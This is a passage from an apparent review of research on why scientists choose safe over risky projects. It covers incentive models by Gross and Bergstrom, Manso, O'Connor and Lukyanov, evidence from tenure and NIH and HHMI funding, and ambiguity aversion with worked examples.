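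In this example, the community's output is 19% below the maximum, but only about a third of that loss comes from caution. If researchers took the same risks but worked at full effort, they would produce about 0.23, which is roughly 6% below the maximum. The rest of the loss comes from researchers working less hard, because the protection that makes failure bearable also gives them less reason to work. These figures depend on the functions chosen, and nobody has estimated those functions from real careers.

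### What the model proves

Gross and Bergstrom prove their main result for the case in which effort affects only the chance of publishing, not the value of what a researcher publishes. Under some technical conditions, the community's rule then always leads researchers to take less risk than would maximise output.

According to the appendix to Gross and Bergstrom's preprint, the best rule rewards a result based on how strongly it suggests that the researcher worked hard or took a risk. If effort affects only the chance of publishing, a major paper is no better evidence of hard work than a minor one, so the community's only reason to reward it more is to encourage risk. But unequal rewards make researchers' livelihoods less secure, so the community stops widening the gap at a point where a little more risk would still raise output.

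In reality, hard work probably makes papers better as well as more likely to be published. Gross and Bergstrom have no proof for this more general case, but they worked through one example in which effort raises both the chance of publication and the average value of published work. They again found that researchers took too little risk and made too little effort, and they expect the same result under most reasonable assumptions. They say the result could fail if major papers were such good evidence of both effort and risk-taking that rewarding them encouraged both. They found no example of this but couldn't rule it out.

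This argument depends more on hidden effort than on hidden risk. If the community could observe effort but not risk, it could pay researchers for working and protect them fully against failure. They would then have no reason to avoid the level of risk that maximises output. Scientists could in principle bill their hours as lawyers do, but Bergstrom told Musser that he wouldn't want anyone "counting face time". By this account, some scientific caution results from not monitoring how hard scientists work.

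The model also depends on researchers disliking insecurity. If a reward four times as large were worth four times as much to them, the community could pay each researcher the value of her discovery, and everyone would choose a risk of one half.

Gross and Bergstrom acknowledge that two of the assumptions are unrealistic. One is that all scientists are alike, so the rule that is best for one researcher is best for all. In practice, scientists with permanent jobs have most of the say over rewards, while applicants for those jobs bear most of the risk. The rules could therefore be harsher than newcomers would choose, a possibility the model cannot represent.

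The model also assumes that each scientist carries out a single study. Someone with several projects can combine safe and risky ones, as in the five-project illustration, and can often rescue something useful from a failure. A longer record also gives a committee more evidence for judging a scientist. One failure is ambiguous, but a run of failures starts to look like idleness or lack of ability, and a committee might forgive an occasional failure by someone with a good record. That would make the problem hardest for people who have no record yet. Gross and Bergstrom leave these questions for later work, and they exclude very large projects such as particle accelerators and space missions, where teams can see who is working.

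Within these limits, the model offers a reason why funders advertise programmes for risky research and then ask applicants what their previous grants produced, which otherwise looks hypocritical. Bergstrom showed Musser a document in which the European Research Council boasted that 80% of the projects in a programme for high-risk research had produced major advances. Gross and Bergstrom think such mixed messages may be a reasonable compromise for funders who can check only results. But the evidence fits less charitable explanations equally well. For example, funders may ask for past results because they want to look successful.

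### Tolerating early failure

A committee that judges one study can't learn much from its failure, but an employer who waits longer can learn more from the order of successes and failures. Manso (2011) used this idea in *Motivating Innovation* to work out how to pay someone to try new methods. He focused mainly on company executives but also applied the argument to research departments.

In Manso's model, a worker can succeed or fail in each of two periods. She can use a conventional method with a known chance of success, try a new method with an unknown chance, or shirk. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but if it succeeds, she learns that it is better than the conventional one. The sensible way to explore is to try the new method, keep it if it works, and otherwise return to the conventional one.

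Suppose a researcher has two periods of work and a conventional method that succeeds 50% of the time. A new method is equally likely to be good, in which case it succeeds 90% of the time, or useless, in which case it never does. Using the conventional method twice gives one success on average. If she tries the new method first and keeps it only if it succeeds, she can expect 0.45 successes in the first period and 0.68 in the second, or 1.13 in total. But she is less likely to have a success after the first period (45% rather than 50%), so an employer who judges her at that point will favour the conventional method, even though it produces less over the two periods.

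| Result in the two periods | Chance if she explores | Chance if she uses the conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | 40.5% | 25% |
| Success, then failure | 4.5% | 25% |
| Failure, then success | 27.5% | 25% |
| Failure, then failure | 27.5% | 25% |

An early success followed by a failure is strong evidence that the worker played it safe. Manso therefore finds that an employer who wants exploration should pay nothing for an early success by itself, but should pay for success in the second period. A worker who fails and then succeeds therefore earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

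Sometimes the employer should even pay for an early failure. This applies when the new method is so unlikely to work at first that failing is a better sign of exploration than succeeding twice, and the conventional method is tempting enough. Because the payment could tempt the worker to do nothing and fail on purpose, the employer has to combine it with a large reward for later success, which a shirker would be likely to miss.

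The worker in Manso's model avoids the new method only because she is paid for early results, which the conventional method is more likely to deliver. She does not dislike risk. Income security matters in this model because it removes a reward for playing safe, whereas in Gross and Bergstrom's model it matters because researchers value it.

Manso also found that contracts covering only one period at a time work well for conventional tasks but badly for exploration. If the employer rewards success in the first period, the worker uses the conventional method, and if the employer rewards failure, she shirks. When the new method takes enough extra effort, no series of short contracts will get her to try it. A researcher on consecutive one-year fellowships is in much the same position, because each funder pays for that year's results and none can promise to reward her for what she discovers three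 years later.

The threat of dismissal discourages shirking, but it also makes the conventional method more attractive, because that method is less likely to end in a failure that gets an employee fired. An employer worried mainly about shirking should therefore dismiss people somewhat too readily, while one worried mainly about employees playing safe should promise to keep some of them even when it would later prefer to let them go. Manso gives two examples of such a promise: tenure, and the fixed period before tenure during which a university usually can't dismiss a researcher.

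That period gives only limited protection. A researcher whose university can't dismiss her for six years can fail in the first two without losing her job, but the tenure committee will still want results in the sixth. Manso's argument suggests that she should explore early and return to conventional work if nothing comes of it. This works only if she can see in time that the new approach is failing, and Manso finds that prompt feedback is essential for exploration. Later studies of research funding have tested parts of the theory.

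### Which laboratories leave successors

Caution could also spread through science without anyone choosing it. In *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, O'Connor treats laboratories as a population under selection. Successful laboratories train students who start laboratories of their own and tend to work as their supervisors did.

O'Connor simulated 100 laboratories, each either conservative or risk-taking. Conservative laboratories succeeded in 80% of rounds and earned one unit of credit per success. Risk-taking laboratories earned between 2 and 20 units per success, depending on the simulation, but succeeded less often. Their success rates were drawn at random, and many never succeeded. In each round, the oldest laboratory in a random sample closed, and the laboratory with the most credit in a second sample produced a successor.

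In O'Connor's simulations, risky work often spread even when it earned much less credit on average than conservative work. In one set of simulations, a risky success earned 5 units of credit. By O'Connor's formula, the average risk-taking laboratory would earn about 0.25 units per round, compared with 0.8 for a conservative one, but the best risk-taking laboratories could earn 0.9. Only laboratories near the top produced successors, so the many failures at the bottom made little difference. Risk-taking won more often when O'Connor made competition stronger by comparing more laboratories before choosing which one would have a successor. The hit-paper case works the same way, but for one researcher instead of a population.

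The result conflicts with the philosopher Kyle Stanford's suggestion that severe competition for jobs makes scientists more conservative. But laboratories in the simulation close because of age, never because of failure, so a risk-taking laboratory can go many rounds without credit and still have a chance to succeed. Real researchers often have to leave before a risky project can succeed. O'Connor acknowledges that young investigators must publish quickly to get a job. The model leaves out this pressure, which might favour dependable projects.

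A student can usually continue a conservative project, but a risky success is harder to pass on. An economist who builds models of household bargaining can teach someone else to build them, but Einstein's students could not count on repeating his success. When O'Connor added this difference to the model, conservative science won. Students of risk-takers still took risks but drew a new success rate, so the best risk-taking laboratories no longer produced generations of successful ones, while conservative laboratories kept producing successors as reliable as themselves.

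When the evolutionary biologist Brandon Ogbunu was choosing a graduate school in 2003, a prospective adviser told him to work on one family of viruses, then pick a related family and apply for a grant to start a laboratory. Ogbunu told Musser that the plan covered ten years of his life, and that it was good advice for "a broken incentive system".

If O'Connor is right about inheritance, larger rewards for risky discoveries may do less than reformers hope, because the scientists who earn them can't pass on what made them successful. O'Connor presents the simulations only as a possible explanation of how conservatism arose, but they show that a field can become more cautious without any scientist in it changing how they work.

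### When failures stay on the record

Researchers also worry that a failure will hurt their reputation. This worry is reasonable, but *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* (Lukyanov, 2025), a theoretical preprint, argues that it doesn't by itself make safe problems the better choice. In the paper's model, everyone can see whether a researcher chose a risky project. They are unsure whether she is competent, and they update their opinion of her when they see how the project turns out.

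Suppose a researcher's colleagues think there is a 50% chance that she is competent. Competent researchers succeed at risky projects 60% of the time, and others succeed 20% of the time, so her overall chance of success is 40%. If she succeeds, her colleagues should raise their estimate to 75%. If she fails, they should lower it to 33%. Her average reputation after the project is 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 33%, which is 50%, the same as before. A safe project that anyone could complete also leaves it at 50%.

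If the researcher's career prospects rise in proportion to her reputation, she has no reason to prefer either the safe project or the risky one. She should choose the safe project if a fall in reputation would hurt her prospects more than an equal rise would help them, and the risky one if the reverse is true. An employer who hires anyone rated above 45% gives her a reason to choose the safe project, while one who hires only people rated above 70% gives her a reason to choose the risky one, since the safe project can never raise her rating that high.

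Lukyanov's published proof shows when a risky project is better or worse than a safe one for small changes in reputation. Lukyanov presents this as a result about how caution changes as reputation grows, but the proof doesn't establish how either project's advantage changes as a researcher becomes better known, except in the proportional case, where neither has an advantage at any level of reputation.

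The example so far counts successes and failures equally, but in many fields failures go unpublished. In Lukyanov's model, an outcome that colleagues never see is worth nothing to the researcher's career. If colleagues see every success but only half of the failures, the risky project in the example has a career value of 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.4, compared with 0.5 for a safe project whose result is always visible. Making every failure visible raises the risky project's value back to 0.5. Lukyanov's example of such a reform is the Registered Report, for which a journal accepts a study based on its design and publishes it whatever the result.

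This conclusion depends on treating an unseen failure as a total loss. That is plausible if the researcher has nothing to put on her CV and her contract is about to end. But if colleagues never heard about the failure, their opinion of her might not change. Her reputation would then stay at 50% after a failure and rise to 75% after a success, for an average of 60%, and hiding failures would encourage risk. The better assumption probably depends on whether the committee counts papers or judges talent.

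If failures become more visible, Lukyanov predicts that well-known researchers will increase their risky work the most, and that a smaller share of their risky projects will succeed because they will attempt less promising ones. Neither prediction has been tested. The first would disappoint anyone hoping to help newcomers, because in the proportional version of the model, the benefit of a visible failure grows with the researcher's existing reputation. Someone whom colleagues think 80% likely to be competent gains four times as much as someone they rate at 20%.

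Registered Reports may also replace caution about null results with caution about what reviewers will accept. Gross and Bergstrom point out that the format protects a researcher against a null result but requires her to persuade reviewers before she begins. Reviewers may never approve a study based on a hunch they don't share. Gross and Bergstrom add that the format suits surveys, clinical trials and replications better than mathematical or theoretical work, where a researcher often can't describe the method until she has found it.

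## How choices change with tenure, funding terms and age

If career pressure makes scientists cautious, they should take more risks once it eases. Tenure eases it most abruptly, and some funders ease it by waiting longer for results. But no one awards tenure or long grants at random, so researchers have to compare the same people before and after a change, or similar people who work on different terms. These comparisons show fairly clearly that pressure affects how much scientists publish. The evidence that it affects how much risk they take is weaker, especially for tenure.

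### Before and after tenure

*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) examines what 12,611 American faculty members in 15 disciplines published in the five years before and after they won tenure. All of them won it between 2012 and 2015.

On average, researchers' output climbed steeply until the year before tenure, then stayed near that peak. The timing matched the tenure decision rather than years of experience, since people who won tenure six years after their doctorate showed the same pattern as people who waited fourteen. Graduates of similar doctoral programmes who moved to Europe or joined government laboratories showed no such turning point. Colleagues' publication rates also became more alike as tenure approached and then diverged, as one would expect if they had all been working towards the same requirement.

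Tripodi and colleagues grouped each person's papers into topics by shared references to see whether tenure also changed what people worked on. About two thirds of the faculty took up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, and about a third dropped one. Almost everyone kept at least one earlier topic. The two-thirds figure is hard to interpret by itself because many researchers would take up something new in any five-year period.

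The study also used Uzzi and colleagues' measure of novelty, which is based on unusual pairings of cited journals. The share of novel papers rose after tenure, and professors tended to publish their most novel paper after the decision. Hit papers, defined as the top 5% by citations, became rarer after tenure, both in number and as a share of papers. Professors tended to publish their most-cited paper before tenure. Among researchers outside the tenure system, the most-cited paper was equally likely to come at any point in their sequence of papers.

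Tripodi and colleagues consider this shift towards more novel but less cited work consistent with the idea that job security encourages risky research, but they don't claim that tenure caused it. The timing is one reason for doubt, because output changes abruptly around tenure, whereas novelty rises without any obvious sharp break. Novelty might rise gradually because professors read more widely as they gain experience. But tenure could also cause a gradual rise, since projects take different lengths of time to be published, so the publication record can't easily distinguish the two explanations.

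### Why hit papers become rarer

Professors who take more risks after tenure should publish more papers that nobody cites and more hit papers, because risky projects fail more often but are supposed to be worth more if they succeed. Wang and colleagues found this pattern for highly novel papers. A rise in novelty after tenure therefore doesn't explain a fall in hits, unless the hits have yet to be recognised. That is possible, because highly novel papers took about four years to overtake ordinary ones, and papers published after tenure had less time to collect citations.

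In *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?* (2018), Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep studied whether professors of economics and finance take bigger risks in their research once they have tenure. The professors published less after tenure, and their most-cited work peaked around the time they received it. Riskier research should produce more failures but also more major successes, so a decline in both output and top work looks more like reduced effort. As in Gross and Bergstrom's hidden-effort model, an outsider who sees only publications can't tell whether a researcher tried something risky and failed or didn't do the work.

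Economists may not be typical, however. Tripodi and colleagues found that output fell after tenure in business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science, but held up in the other ten disciplines, which mostly organise their work around laboratories. In those fields, a majority of professors published more per year after tenure than before. One plausible reason is that a tenured laboratory head can keep her post without a new grant but can't pay her doctoral students and postdocs without one, so she still has to show results every few years. If so, few biologists ever escape career pressure, and tenure is a poor test of what they would do without it.

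*The national survey of academic researchers* (Myers, Tham and colleagues, 2026), which covered professors at about 150 American universities, found that older and younger professors divided their time very differently. The survey's 2023 preprint, *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research*, reports that administrative duties often increase sharply when a professor receives tenure, and that these duties can account for much of the decline in research hours. A professor who becomes head of her department may therefore have fewer hit papers because she has less time for research, even if she is as bold and hardworking as before.

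Hit rates could also fall after tenure without any change in behaviour. Suppose every professor in a group has a 5% chance of producing a hit with each paper, both before and after tenure. If a committee promotes only those with at least one hit among their first ten papers, about 40% will succeed. Their hit rate will average 12.5% before tenure, because the committee has picked the lucky ones, and 5% afterwards. Real committees consider much more than hits, so the effect must be smaller in practice. But everyone in Tripodi and colleagues' sample had won tenure, and professors with disappointing records before the decision were less likely to be in it. The study compares each professor with her own earlier record, but that doesn't remove this problem.

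The best clue comes from about 5,000 professors who started a new topic after tenure. Their early papers on the topics they later kept had the highest hit rate. Their later papers on those topics did much worse. Their papers on new topics were more novel and did better than the continuations. If risk-taking explained the decline, the new topics should have done worst. The pattern fits a simpler explanation, that the problems that earned a professor tenure gradually yield less and she moves on to better ones. This evidence isn't decisive, because someone who spent three years on a new topic and published nothing would not appear among the 5,000.

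### Funders who wait

Funding terms allow a cleaner comparison than tenure in one respect, because two scientists at the same career stage can work under very different rules. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American charity, supports selected biomedical scientists, called investigators. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso describe HHMI as tolerating early failure, rewarding long-term success and giving investigators great freedom to experiment. Scientists with grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) face shorter review cycles and have much less room to fail. This contrast resembles the one in Manso's theory, in which an employer who wants exploration should put little weight on early results.

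*Funding Breakthrough Research at the NIH* (Azoulay, 2015), a teaching case for management students, describes NIH grants that mostly lasted three to five years. Investigators filed thorough annual reports, which officials checked against the aims of the original proposal. According to the case, departing from those aims was risky for anyone and "bordered on career suicide for an untenured faculty member". HHMI appointments now last seven years, and the institute puts less weight on preliminary data.

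Azoulay and colleagues estimated the effect of these terms by comparing how the work of HHMI investigators and NIH-funded scientists with similar records changed over time. The HHMI investigators produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate, and changes in the direction of their research suggested they were exploring new lines of inquiry. Stephan and Franzoni (2023) summarise the study as finding both more hits and more flops.

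HHMI chooses people it expects to do outstanding work, so its investigators would probably have more hits than other scientists even if its terms made no difference. But if they were simply better scientists, they should also have had fewer flops. They had more of both, which suggests that they were taking more risks, unless they were just publishing more papers of every kind.

Selection could still explain some of the difference. HHMI may look for scientists who are about to attempt something ambitious, and comparing past publications would not reveal those plans. Stephan and Franzoni also question what drives the result, since HHMI investigators receive freedom, patience, money and prestige together. If money is what matters, the NIH could achieve the same thing with larger grants, without changing how it treats failure. Manso's theory predicts that patience matters most, but the comparison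 can't separate it from the other three.

The NIH also has grants meant for exploration, though their terms don't always suit the purpose. Stephan and Franzoni describe one, the R21, which provides up to $275,000 over two years. It attracts about half as many applications as the R01, the NIH's main research grant, and applicants are slightly less likely to succeed. Two years leaves little time to discover that an idea doesn't work and try another. Early-career researchers can also use the money to strengthen a first R01 application, which is sensible but gives them a reason to spend an exploratory grant on whatever is most likely to produce convincing preliminary results. The NIH makes few grants explicitly for high-risk research. In 2021, it made 106, or 1.4% of the awards of comparable size and purpose.

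Predictable funding may matter as much as patient funding. *Funding Landscape of Early-Career Scientists*, by Raptis, Gasque and colleagues (2026), examines heliophysics, the study of the Sun and its effects on space and the planets. NASA's programme for early-career investigators in the field funded 13 of 47 proposals in 2022 and 5 of 88 in 2024. It does not run every year, and applicants must be within ten years of their final degree, so someone who fails once may have few further chances. In a survey of 30 established researchers, most thought that newcomers now face a harder funding environment than they had. They said that knowing opportunities would recur had helped them become independent more than those opportunities being easy to win. The survey didn't cover whether uncertainty pushed anyone towards safer topics, but scientists who can't count on a second application have good reason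 to choose a first proposal that reviewers are unlikely to reject.

### Which grants the NIH renews

HHMI's results don't show that the NIH punishes risk, because the NIH could encourage risk less than HHMI does without penalising it. Testing for a penalty requires comparing what happens to NIH grantees who take different amounts of risk. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, the Azoulay and Greenblatt study mentioned earlier, makes this comparison using 103,164 grant cycles that began between 1980 and 2015. A cycle is one period of funding, after which the investigator can apply for another. About 45% of the cycles led to a renewal.

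Azoulay and Greenblatt measured risk in four ways, all based on the papers a grant produced. Two use medical subject headings, the topic labels that professional indexers attach to biomedical articles. The table compares the riskiest tenth of grants with the least risky tenth, after adjusting for the investigator's career, the institution and the review panel. The last column also adjusts for how many papers the investigator published and how prestigious the journals were.

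| Measure | What makes a grant risky | Lower renewal rate, in percentage points | With publications taken into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between its most and least cited papers | 9.5 | 4.3 |
| Disruption | A paper that later work cites without citing its references | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Pivoting | Pairs of topics new to the investigator | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Standing out | Pairs of topics that no one else funded through the same panel proposed that year | 4.0 | 3.0 |

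Risky grants fared worse on every measure, but the size of the penalty for the first two depends heavily on whether one adjusts for publications. If a panel refuses to renew a bold project because it yielded few papers, that refusal is part of the penalty for taking risks, and adjusting for publications hides it. But if less capable investigators tend to produce both fewer papers and more erratic ones, the unadjusted penalty reflects their lack of skill rather than the risks they took.

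The first two measures also have a more basic weakness. Azoulay and Greenblatt define risk-taking as a choice a scientist makes beforehand, but the gap between a grant's best and worst papers is an outcome. The gap also tends to be wider for grants that produce more papers, because there are more chances of an unusually good or bad one. Pivoting and standing out are closer to choices, since a scientist usually knows when she is moving into an unfamiliar subject or one that her peers ignore.

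The result for pivoting is therefore the most convincing of the four. The effect is larger after accounting for publications, so a lack of papers can't explain it. It also appears among investigators who had told the NIH in advance that they would change direction. A panel had approved their plans and the NIH had funded them, but those who carried them out were still less likely to have their grants renewed. Changing topic has disadvantages of its own, which may explain some of the panels' reluctance.

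These figures come from the February 2025 version. The abstract of the latest revision of *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* gives no numbers but still reports markedly lower renewal rates on all four measures. Azoulay and Greenblatt describe the results as associations, not proof of cause and effect. They also think the true penalty may be larger, because every investigator in the sample had already won a first grant. In 2015, only about 16% of applications for a new grant succeeded, and nobody outside the NIH can see how risky the rejected ones were. Azoulay (2023) proposed using the agency's internal records to find out, and running randomised experiments on ways to reform its reviews.

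Grants were more likely to be renewed if their papers were novel, meaning that they combined topics that had only recently appeared together in the literature. This advantage was about as large as the penalty for risk. One reason may be that cautious funders still have a duty to support new ideas, and can meet it with projects that look innovative but will probably work. For example, the idea that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers contradicted decades of medical opinion but was fairly straightforward to test.

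Novelty is therefore a doubtful measure of risk in the tenure study as well. If a professor can make her work more novel without making it riskier, a rise in novelty after tenure doesn't show that she has become bolder. She may even have been responding to what grant panels reward.

### A larger penalty for newcomers

On most measures, the penalty was larger for investigators with their first major NIH grant and for those within ten years of finishing their training. It was smaller for members of the US National Academy of Sciences, although there were too few of them for a precise estimate. Newcomers often have to move away from their supervisors' research to show that they are independent, but moving further away increases their risk of losing their grants.

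Some penalty for risk could be justified, since a panel has limited money and many risky proposals are bad ideas. But Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that a sensible funder should be most tolerant of risk when it knows least about what a project might be worth, as with a newcomer or an unfamiliar subject. The NIH appears to do the reverse. To see whether companies used the research, they also counted how often patents cited papers from renewed grants. Riskier grants led to more patent citations on all four measures, though the result for extreme outcomes reversed after an adjustment for earlier productivity. If risky grants must meet a higher standard to be renewed, those that are renewed should on average be better, and the patent results are roughly consistent with this. Patents are a narrow test, however, since much valuable biology never leads to one.

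Another, less troubling explanation for the larger penalty for newcomers is that a panel may have little besides the first grant to judge them by. Whatever the reason, newcomers have more to lose from the same choice.

### What scientists say they want

Scientists say they would take more risks if funders let them. Fast Grants, a programme that gave researchers money quickly during the Covid-19 pandemic, surveyed the scientists it had supported. According to Azoulay and Greenblatt, 78% said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies' demands did not constrain them. The changes included more ambitious programmes, new topics, and hypotheses that others thought unlikely to succeed.

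In the survey, 78% of respondents said they would change their research programme significantly if their funding were unrestricted, which is evidence that many scientists don't work on the problems they would choose for themselves. Not all of them would necessarily choose risky problems, because moving to a neighbouring topic with equally reliable results would also be a significant change. The respondents had also sought out an unusual funder, and people tend to describe themselves as more adventurous than they are. With unrestricted funding, they would still need publications for their next promotion.

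An experiment in *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) comes closer to observing a choice. A large sample of active biomedical researchers chose between hypothetical proposals that had received different sets of review scores. Funding agencies typically rank proposals by their average score, which works against ideas that some reviewers love and others dislike, but the researchers valued disagreement among reviewers. This suggests that grant decisions may be more cautious than the scientists who advise on them, partly because of how agencies combine the scores. However, the researchers were choosing how to spend someone else's money, and a scientist who wants the NIH to fund risky projects could still prefer not to risk her own laboratory on one.

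Temperament matters too. In a national survey, Myers and colleagues asked professors how risky they thought their own research was. Three of the strongest predictors of their answers were the share of their time they spent raising money, their willingness to take risks in their private lives, and how far their research aimed to generate new hypotheses rather than test existing ones. The link with private life suggests that disposition draws some people to risky research, regardless of their contracts. Alternatively, people who see themselves as risk-takers may describe everything they do as risky.

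The link with fundraising is harder to interpret. Professors who rely on grants may come to see their research as risky because so much depends on it, or those with risky projects may have to apply for grants more often. The survey recorded each professor's situation only once, so the order is unknown. Only 3.3% of the professors contacted (4,357 of 130,785) completed it, although their publication and grant records closely resembled those of the wider population.

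### Are younger scientists more cautious?

The evidence on age doesn't suggest that newcomers do the most conventional work, even though they face the most pressure. Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019), in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, searched the text of biomedical articles for recently introduced ideas and found that younger researchers were more likely than older ones to build on them. The papers most likely to build on new ideas had a young first author and a more experienced last author, who in biomedicine usually runs the laboratory.

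This study and the one that found professors' work becomes more novel after tenure measure different things, so their results do not necessarily conflict. A recent graduate may know a technique that did not exist when her supervisor trained, while a professor with twenty years of reading is better placed to connect two old literatures that nobody has combined. Either kind of work would count as novel in one study but might not in the other.

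Neither study measures risk directly, and a new idea can be the safe choice for a young scientist, who has little invested in older methods and may get easy results from the newest technique before the field becomes crowded. The combination of a young first author and an experienced last author also suggests that newcomers try new ideas partly because working with a senior scientist protects them if the ideas fail. A doctoral student in an established laboratory can test a new method on its equipment and return to the laboratory's main project if the method doesn't work. She loses that protection when she starts her own laboratory.

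Comparisons by age also leave out scientists who have left. In *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019), Wang, Jones and Wang studied scientists who had narrowly missed winning an NIH grant early in their careers. According to Raptis and colleagues' summary, a single near miss predicted a more than 10% chance of leaving the NIH system permanently, though those who stayed later outperformed the narrow winners. If scientists who take risks early are more likely to miss out on grants and leave, a comparison of thirty-year-olds with the scientists who remain at fifty would show caution increasing with age, even if no individual had changed.

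A better test is to give scientists of different ages similar grants and see whose research changes. The European Research Council awards large, long grants to individual researchers, with separate competitions for early-career and advanced scientists. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan compared how the work of winners and unsuccessful applicants changed after the decision, using novelty as a stand-in for risk. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reports that early-career winners became more likely than unsuccessful applicants to do risky research, but advanced winners did not.

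This is the most direct evidence that pressure holds younger scientists back, although the difference could also arise if rejected applicants became more cautious while the winners did not change. The advanced scientists may not have responded because they already had enough security to work on what they liked. However, the scientists most likely to use the freedom had a harder time getting it, because the council was less likely to fund applicants with a history of novel work, especially those early in their careers.

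## Dislike of unknown odds as a separate reason for caution

Career pressure can make a researcher avoid a problem she will probably fail to solve. Even if her job is secure, she may also avoid a problem because she can't tell how likely she is to fail. This dislike of unknown odds is called ambiguity aversion. It differs from risk aversion, which applies even when the odds are known. The difference matters for efforts to make scientists bolder, because a permanent post protects a researcher against failure but doesn't tell her how likely failure is. Psychologists and economists have found ambiguity aversion in many experiments with bets, but it is much less clear whether it affects how scientists choose their problems.

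### Ellsberg's urns

The decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg made the idea famous. His 1961 paper, *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, describes bets that many reasonable people make even though these choices break the rules of rational choice that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954.

In one version of the Ellsberg paradox, Urn 1 contains 50 black balls and 50 white ones. Urn 2 contains 100 balls, each black or white, but the player doesn't know how many there are of each. She wins $100 if she bets on the colour that is drawn. According to Futility Closet's *The Ellsberg Paradox* (2016), most people don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to draw from Urn 1 whichever colour they choose.

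No single estimate of the chance of drawing black from Urn 2 fits both of the player's preferences. If she prefers to bet on black from Urn 1, where the chance is 50%, she must think the chance of black from Urn 2 is below 50%. If she also prefers to bet on white from Urn 1, she must think the chance of white from Urn 2 is below 50%, which puts the chance of black above 50%. Risk aversion can't explain these preferences, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing, and even a very cautious player should want the best chance of the $100.

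Econport, an online resource for economics experiments, describes a version with a single urn of 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People typically prefer a bet on red to a bet on black. But if yellow also wins, they typically prefer "black or yellow", which has exactly 60 winning balls, to "red or yellow", which has anywhere from 30 to 90. Adding the same winning colour to both bets reverses their preference, which violates Savage's rules.

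Ellsberg considered this behaviour deliberate and orderly. He thought people act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates suggest, without actually expecting the worst. The size of the effect is disputed. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for the point at which people were indifferent between Ellsberg's risky and ambiguous bets, and found that ambiguity aversion was only a secondary phenomenon. Some players may also suspect that the experimenter has filled Urn 2 to make them lose. Research problems aren't rigged against scientists in this way, so caution that comes from this suspicion shouldn't carry over to science.

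### The worst-case rule

In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler published a mathematical rule that fits Ellsberg's bets. A person who can't settle on one probability considers a set of them, *C*. She calculates an option's expected utility under each probability in the set and values the option at the lowest result:

*V*(option) = the minimum, over all *P* in *C*, of the option's expected utility under *P*

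She then chooses the option with the highest *V*. For example, suppose she thinks that between 40 and 60 of the balls in Urn 2 are black. If she values money in proportion to its amount, a bet on either colour from that urn is worth $40 to her, because there may be only 40 balls of that colour. Either bet on Urn 1 is worth $50, so she prefers Urn 1 for both colours.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy five conditions chooses as if she followed this rule. The condition that captures the dislike of unknown odds is that a person who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. For example, a player who is indifferent between betting on black and on white from Urn 2 can put half her stake on each and be sure of winning $50 whatever the urn contains.

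The same rule can apply to research. Suppose Problems A and B are each worth 10 points if solved and nothing otherwise, and a researcher values 10 points exactly twice as much as 5, so risk aversion doesn't affect her choice. Problem A calls for an established method that succeeds 40% of the time. Problem B calls for a new method, and she knows only that its chance of success is between 20% and 80%.

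Problem A has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 = 4 points. Problem B's expected value is between 2 and 8 points, with a midpoint of 5. A scientist who follows the worst-case rule compares A's 4 points with B's minimum of 2 and chooses A.

If the researcher had to put a single number on B's chance of success, she might well say 0.5. By that estimate, B is more likely to succeed than A and is worth just as much if it does. Even someone who disliked risk, or badly needed a publishable result, should then choose B. Ambiguity aversion can therefore lead a researcher to choose the problem that, by her own best estimate, is less likely to succeed.

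The rule depends only on B's lowest value, so raising the top of B's range from 0.8 to 1 would change nothing. Narrowing the range to 0.45–0.55 would make B the better choice, because its lowest value would then be 4.5. How cautious the rule is depends on how wide a range the researcher considers. Ellsberg's description suggests a milder rule, which gives some weight to the worst case and the rest to the best estimate. If the worst case has weight *w*, B is worth 5(1 − *w*) + 2*w*, or 5 − 3*w*, and the researcher chooses A only if *w* is more than one third.

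*Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if the chosen option does at least as well as the alternative under every probability in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected value is at least as high as the alternative's. Neither A nor B is objectively rational, because B is better if its chance of success is above 0.4 and A is better if it is below. The worst-case rule is one way to choose when the researcher's evidence doesn't settle which option is better.

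Someone who follows the rule can also hedge. Suppose the chance of solving B is *p* and the chance of solving a third problem, C, is 1 − *p*, perhaps because work on the two problems relies on rival theories of the same disease. Each problem on its own has a worst-case value of only 2 points. But if a researcher can split her time between them and earn half the usual points for each success, she can expect 5*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 points whichever theory is right, which is more than the 4 points from A.

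### What a pilot study is worth

Now suppose the researcher could give up 0.2 points to run a quick pilot study that would reveal B's true chance of success. She would go on to B if that chance was above 0.4, and otherwise return to A. The table shows her expected points from each plan.

| | A | B | Pilot first |
|---|---|---|---|
| If B's true chance is 0.2 | 4 | 2 | 3.8 |
| If B's true chance is 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 4.8 |
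| If B's true chance is 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 7.8 |
| Average, if all chances from 0.2 to 0.8 are equally likely | 4 | 5 | 5.13 |
| Worst case | 4 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Halfway between average and worst case | 4 | 3.5 | 4.47 |

If the researcher runs the pilot, one third of the time she finds that B's chance of success is below 0.4 and returns to A, which is worth 4 points. The other two thirds of the time she continues with B, whose chance then averages 0.6, for an average of 6 points. Her overall average is 5.33 points, or 5.13 after subtracting 0.2 points for the pilot.

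The pilot is worth running because it leaves her only 0.2 points behind the better problem, whatever B's true chance is. Without it, she could end up 4 points behind by committing to A or 2 points behind by committing to B.

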